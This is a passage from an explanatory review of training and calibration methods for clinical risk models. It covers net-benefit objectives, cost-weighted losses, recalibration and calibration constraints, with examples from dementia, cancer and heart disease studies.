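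The same calculation works for the dementia model that Dadu and colleagues tested in UK Biobank. Of 5,028 people, the model flagged 52 who later received a diagnosis and 1,178 who did not. At a 2% threshold, acting on its flags would have a net benefit of about 0.006, compared with −0.007 for acting on everyone. At a 10% threshold, acting on the same flags would have a net benefit of −0.016, which is worse than doing nothing, although a doctor with that threshold would use a stricter cut-off. The model's AUC is 0.86 regardless of the threshold.

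### The case for training on net benefit

Researchers normally calculate net benefit after they have trained a model. In *Net benefit as an objective function during development of machine learning algorithms*, Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025) proposed using it as the training objective. They hypothesised that minimising an ordinary loss sometimes fails to produce the model with the highest net benefit, cited preliminary evidence for this, and asked for research into when it holds.

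A decision requires less information than a probability. A doctor who treats every patient with a risk above 10% will treat a patient whether the model predicts a risk of 60% or 80%. The log loss still rewards the model for getting this difference right. A very flexible model can do so without making its other predictions worse, but a simple one may have to give up accuracy near 10% to gain it elsewhere.

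*Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a measurement for which the log odds of disease rise slowly at low values and steeply at high values. Logistic regression can fit only one straight line, so minimizing the log loss produces a compromise between the two slopes. A line fitted to the part near the doctor's threshold would lead to better decisions, even though its probabilities would be badly wrong elsewhere. In this example, the compromise yields a gain in net benefit of 0.036, compared with a best possible gain of 0.063.

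### Two obstacles

Most training methods improve a model by making small changes to its weights that reduce the loss. This does not work with net benefit. If the treatment threshold is 10%, raising an ill person's predicted risk from 6% to 9% leaves net benefit unchanged, because she remains untreated. Raising it from 9.9% to 10.1% adds a true positive. At almost any setting of the weights, a small enough change has no effect on net benefit, so the training method cannot use net benefit to choose which way to adjust them.

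Gorgels and colleagues replaced the sudden jump with a gradual slope:

smooth net benefit = (1/n) Σ σ(k(fᵢ − p)) × [yᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) × p/(1 − p)]

Here fᵢ is a person's predicted risk, yᵢ is 1 if the person falls ill and 0 otherwise, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The σ term turns "treated or not" into a fraction. With p at 10% and k at 10, someone with a predicted risk of 30% counts as 88% treated, and someone at 5% as 38% treated. A larger k makes the slope steeper and the approximation closer, but also brings back the original problem.

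Training on the smooth version can still get stuck in a poor solution. Gorgels and colleagues therefore started with a model already trained on the log loss, raised k from 1 to 4 to 10, and kept the model with the highest true net benefit.

The other obstacle is that thresholds differ between doctors, as they did for the ovarian operation, and between patients. A model trained for a threshold of 10% may lead to poor decisions for someone whose threshold is 30%. Researchers can train on the average net benefit over a range of thresholds, but the wider the range, the closer the task comes to estimating all probabilities accurately, which the log loss already rewards.

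### Tests of the hypothesis

Gorgels and colleagues first tried their method on 3,781 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 630 of whom developed coronary heart disease within 15 years. They used three kinds of model and thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%. Average net benefit was slightly lower with the new objective than with the log loss in every comparison. For logistic regression at the 10% threshold, for example, it was 0.0948 with the new objective and 0.0967 with the log loss.

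They then used 44 varied public datasets, mostly at two thresholds each. After they removed cases in which logistic regression was already almost perfect or almost useless, 59 comparisons remained. The table gives net benefit divided by the share of people with the outcome, so a perfect model would score 1.

| Model | Trained on log loss | Trained on smooth net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5669 | 0.5765 |
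| Generalised additive model (adds up curves, not straight lines) | 0.5921 | 0.5625 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.6745 | 0.6723 to 0.6735 |

Only logistic regression improved, and the 95% confidence interval for its gain of 0.0096 just includes zero. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost while keeping the log loss raised the score by 0.108, about eleven times as much. The gains for logistic regression tended to be larger in datasets where XGBoost had a bigger advantage over it. This fits the example of the bent line, since a more flexible model can follow the bend without changing the loss.

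When Gorgels and colleagues cut the training sets down, in some cases to a few hundred people, the gain for logistic regression disappeared (0.5542 with the log loss and 0.5505 with smooth net benefit). This matters for neurodegenerative disease, where Ran and colleagues had 33 people who developed symptoms and Petersen and colleagues had about 80. The comparison may slightly favor the log loss, because Gorgels and colleagues kept penalty settings chosen for it in two of the three kinds of model. But they tuned XGBoost separately for net benefit, and it did not improve either.

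Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, avoided the smoothing. Their model is a points system, like the scores doctors add up by hand, in which each measurement gets a whole number of points. Because the points can take only a limited number of values, an optimisation program can search the combinations for the one with the highest net benefit, averaged over ten thresholds from 0% to 90%. The search is slow, and on several datasets it reached its ten-minute limit before the program could prove it had found the best combination.

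On eight public datasets, on subjects including breast tumours, heart disease, poisonous mushrooms and spam, the system's net benefit did not differ significantly from that of logistic regression, XGBoost or the other alternatives. Eight datasets are too few to detect a small difference. The system was better calibrated than two of the alternatives and used fewer measurements than ordinary logistic regression, which may be reason enough to prefer it in a clinic. However, two quite different methods of training on net benefit have now shown no clear improvement in net benefit.

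This is probably because a model with accurate probabilities already makes the best decision at every threshold. Training on net benefit can help only when a model trained on log loss gives inaccurate probabilities near the threshold.

### Why the right costs can make training worse

A simpler and much older way to account for the clinical harm of errors is to weight the loss for each kind of error by how serious it is. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the loss for each patient with pneumonia is multiplied by 99. Unlike net benefit, the weighted loss stays smooth, which makes it easier to train on.

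Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared two ways of using such weights. In weighted training, they trained a neural network directly on the weighted log loss. In the alternative, they trained the same network on the ordinary log loss and adjusted its predictions afterwards. With two classes, the adjustment turns an estimated probability q into

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

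They then scored both on the weighted log loss, the quantity that weighted training is supposed to minimise. The tasks were making diagnoses from chest X-rays and recognising everyday images. Each row of the table gives extra weight to a different class. Lower scores are better, and each figure is the average of five training runs.

| Class with 99 times the weight | Weighted training | Ordinary training, adjusted afterwards |
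|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Infiltration (hazy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 |

Ordinary training did better in every row. For pneumonia, its worst run (0.755) beat the best run of weighted training (0.796), where lower is better. The effect on diagnoses was smaller. A score for correct classification, using the same weights, rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but did not change for an enlarged heart or infiltration.

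Autor and colleagues explain this by separating what a network learns about an image from what it then predicts. A network trained with the 99-fold weight should report a probability of 92% for an X-ray with a true 10% chance of pneumonia, 99% for one with a 50% chance, and 99.9% for one with a 90% chance. These inflated predictions suit the decision, because someone who considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm should treat anyone with a risk above 1%. But the three predictions are almost the same, so the network gains little from learning to tell the X-rays apart. Networks learn in small steps, and the features that separate a 10% risk from a 50% risk may also help to separate 0.5% from 2%, which fall on opposite sides of the 1% threshold. Ordinary training rewards the network for learning those features.

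This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly, and random noise could produce the same result. Only 0.3% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, but with the weights those few images make up about 23% of the total, so any oddities they share would strongly influence the network. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation and find it incomplete, because weighted training beat ordinary training when they left the ordinary predictions unadjusted. That comparison does not rule out noise, since unadjusted predictions ignore the weights and would score badly under either explanation.

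The weight of 99 is also extreme, and Autor and colleagues published the work as a working paper without peer review. Earlier studies of two-class tasks mostly found little difference between applying the costs during training and applying them afterwards. But adjusting afterwards has a practical advantage, because a doctor can apply a new threshold to the same model when a better drug arrives or a patient has different priorities, while weighted training would require a new model each time.

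Dementia researchers often balance the groups in their training data, as Bron and colleagues did for their network. This has the same effect as giving extra weight to the smaller group. If a network trained this way gives someone a 50% probability of disease, but only 2% of the people a doctor tests have it, the probability adjusted for that prevalence is 2%.

### Recalibration after training

The adjustments above assume that the original probabilities are accurate. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, Ghawami (2026) checked this assumption for models that predict cancer survival from microscope images of tumours and genetic data. The audit covered 11 model designs and five types of cancer. Each test compared predicted with observed survival at the median time of death, in patients whose data were not used to train the model.

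The models failed 166 of 290 calibration tests after correction for multiple testing. The best ranking did not guarantee accurate probabilities. One model had the highest C-index in the audit, 0.817 for brain tumours, but failed all five of its calibration tests for that disease.

The total may overstate how often the models were miscalibrated. In 275 of the tests, including 154 of the failures, the models had produced only a risk score. Ghawami converted it into survival probabilities with a method that assumes constant hazard ratios, so some of the errors may come from the conversion. The other 15 tests used three breast cancer models that were trained to give survival probabilities, and 12 of those tests failed. With so few deaths per test, the statistical method also rejects well-calibrated models too often, perhaps 20% of the time, which would produce about 58 failures by chance. The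 observed total is still much higher. The audit is a preprint by a single researcher, and nobody appears to have repeated it.

Ghawami blames the training objective, suggesting that the survival version of the log loss rewards ranking without penalising wrong probabilities. This is doubtful, because the log loss does penalise wrong probabilities, and its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities are correct. Overfitting is a more likely cause. The breast cancer data contained only 149 deaths among 1,004 patients, and a large network can memorise details of so few cases and become overconfident. In the wider audit, designs that combined images and genes in a simple, constrained way failed 19 of 75 tests, while two more flexible designs failed 114 of 150.

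For the three breast cancer models, Ghawami then tried Platt scaling, which uses a logistic regression with two parameters to make a model's probabilities more accurate. Ghawami fitted each correction to patients outside the group used to test it. Without adjusting for multiple testing, the three models failed 14 of 15 tests before Platt scaling and 6 after it. The C-index stayed the same because Platt scaling moves predictions up or down without changing their order. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, left 12 of 15 tests failing, probably because it overfitted the few hundred patients available.

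Recalibration can change treatment decisions even when it doesn't change how patients are ranked. If a model predicts twice the true odds of disease for every patient, recalibration lowers a predicted risk of 40% to 25% and one of 20% to 11%. With a treatment threshold of 15%, the patient at 20% would be treated before recalibration but not after.

Recalibration has also worked in ALS, where Westeneng and colleagues largely corrected their survival predictions for centres such as Ulm by adjusting the baseline. Recalibration requires local patients with known outcomes. A memory clinic could collect these outcomes for a two-year forecast, but it would need records going back 20 years to recalibrate a 20-year forecast for healthy 60-year-olds.

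### Calibration as a constraint

Recalibration often relies on a small set of patients held back from training. In 2025, Suttaket and Kok (2025), in *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization*, proposed using all the training data instead. Their model, GRADUATE, minimises a survival version of the log loss, but only among solutions that meet a calibration requirement. For every group g that the researchers name in advance, and every time t,

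average of S(t | x) over group g = Kaplan–Meier estimate for group g at time t

where S(t | x) is the predicted probability that a person with measurements x has not had the event by time t. The groups can overlap and include the whole population, so a model might have to be correct on average for women, for Black patients and for everyone. An ordinary loss gives a small group little influence, since errors about its members barely change the average.

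Suttaket and Kok report that GRADUATE was better calibrated than four alternatives on three medical datasets, both overall and within groups, and had the best balance between calibration and ranking. Pfohl (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, had already argued for focusing on calibrated models that predict well for all patient populations. For dementia, a calibration constraint might help with the differences between racial groups that Thrasher and colleagues found, but those were differences in ranking, which the constraint does not directly address.

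The constraint covers only averages, so errors in opposite directions within a group can still cancel out. It also uses the Kaplan–Meier curve as its reference, although that method overstates dementia risk where many people die of other causes. In the earlier example of 1,000 people aged 80, the constraint would push the average predicted risk towards 44% instead of the correct 35%. A version for dementia would need the Aalen–Johansen estimate.

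The nearest comparison within neurodegenerative disease is Thrasher and colleagues' networks, in which a loss designed to improve calibration made only a small difference. None of the networks used net benefit in training.

### Calibrated predictions that change nothing

A calibrated model can still be of little use. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models on patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, then tested the models at other hospitals. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within five years, which could help doctors decide who needs chemotherapy.

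A model from Graz, Austria, was well calibrated for patients in Cleveland, where the risk of recurrence was similarly low. But its predictions there ranged only from about 20% to 45%, so a doctor with a treatment threshold below 20% would treat every patient, and the model's net benefit was nearly the same as treating everyone. Models from Yokohama and Rotterdam predicted risks from about 30% to 90% for patients at Johns Hopkins, and they did better than treating everyone or no one over a useful range of thresholds.

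A model that assigned every 55-year-old a 5% risk of dementia by age 75, the average that Du and colleagues estimated, would be calibrated for the population but would never distinguish one person from another. Chi and Birbil cite a 2016 proof by Van Calster and colleagues that acting on a model is never worse than treating everyone or no one, provided that its predictions are accurate at each level of risk. Calibration therefore protects patients from a misleading model, but a model improves on treating everyone or no one only if its predicted risks fall on both sides of the treatment threshold.

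### Wrong labels and missing patients

None of these methods changes what the labels record. If a model flags a volunteer who is labeled "healthy" but will develop dementia in six years, net benefit counts her as a false positive and the model's score falls. Replacing the log loss with net benefit would still train the model to overlook her. Giving missed patients more weight would make the model flag more people, but it would still first flag those who most resemble patients with established dementia.

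Recalibration cannot help much either. The invented classifier that relied mainly on a late-changing measurement had an AUC of 0.53 when tested ten years before symptoms. If 5% of the people tested will fall ill, a perfectly recalibrated version would give nearly everyone a risk between 4% and 6%. Those risks would be well calibrated, but a doctor who acts only on risks above 10% would never act on them.

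Net benefit also gives every true positive the same value. *The continuous net benefit* uses the example of statins, where a true positive is someone who receives the drug and would have had a heart attack or similar event without it. Records do not show what would have happened to treated patients without treatment, which is why the pneumonia model rated asthma as protective. The formula also does not account for differences in treatment effect. If lanabecestat did work only in slow progressors, a net benefit calculated from predicted decline would still favour treating rapid progressors.

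Missing patients are a separate problem. Bertsimas and colleagues adapt a model to a new population by weighting each training patient by

w = (how common such patients are in the new population) / (how common they are in the training data)

In most of their tests, this weighting improved calibration and hardly affected ranking. If people with early, symptomless disease make up 10% of the new population and 2% of the training data, each gets a weight of 5. If the training data contain none, the formula divides by zero, and no choice of weights can supply the missing information. Having only a few is almost as bad. In TADPOLE's training data, 18 people went from normal cognition to a worse diagnosis within 1.4 years. Counting each one ten times would give them the influence of 180 people, but the model would still have only 18 examples of how the disease begins.
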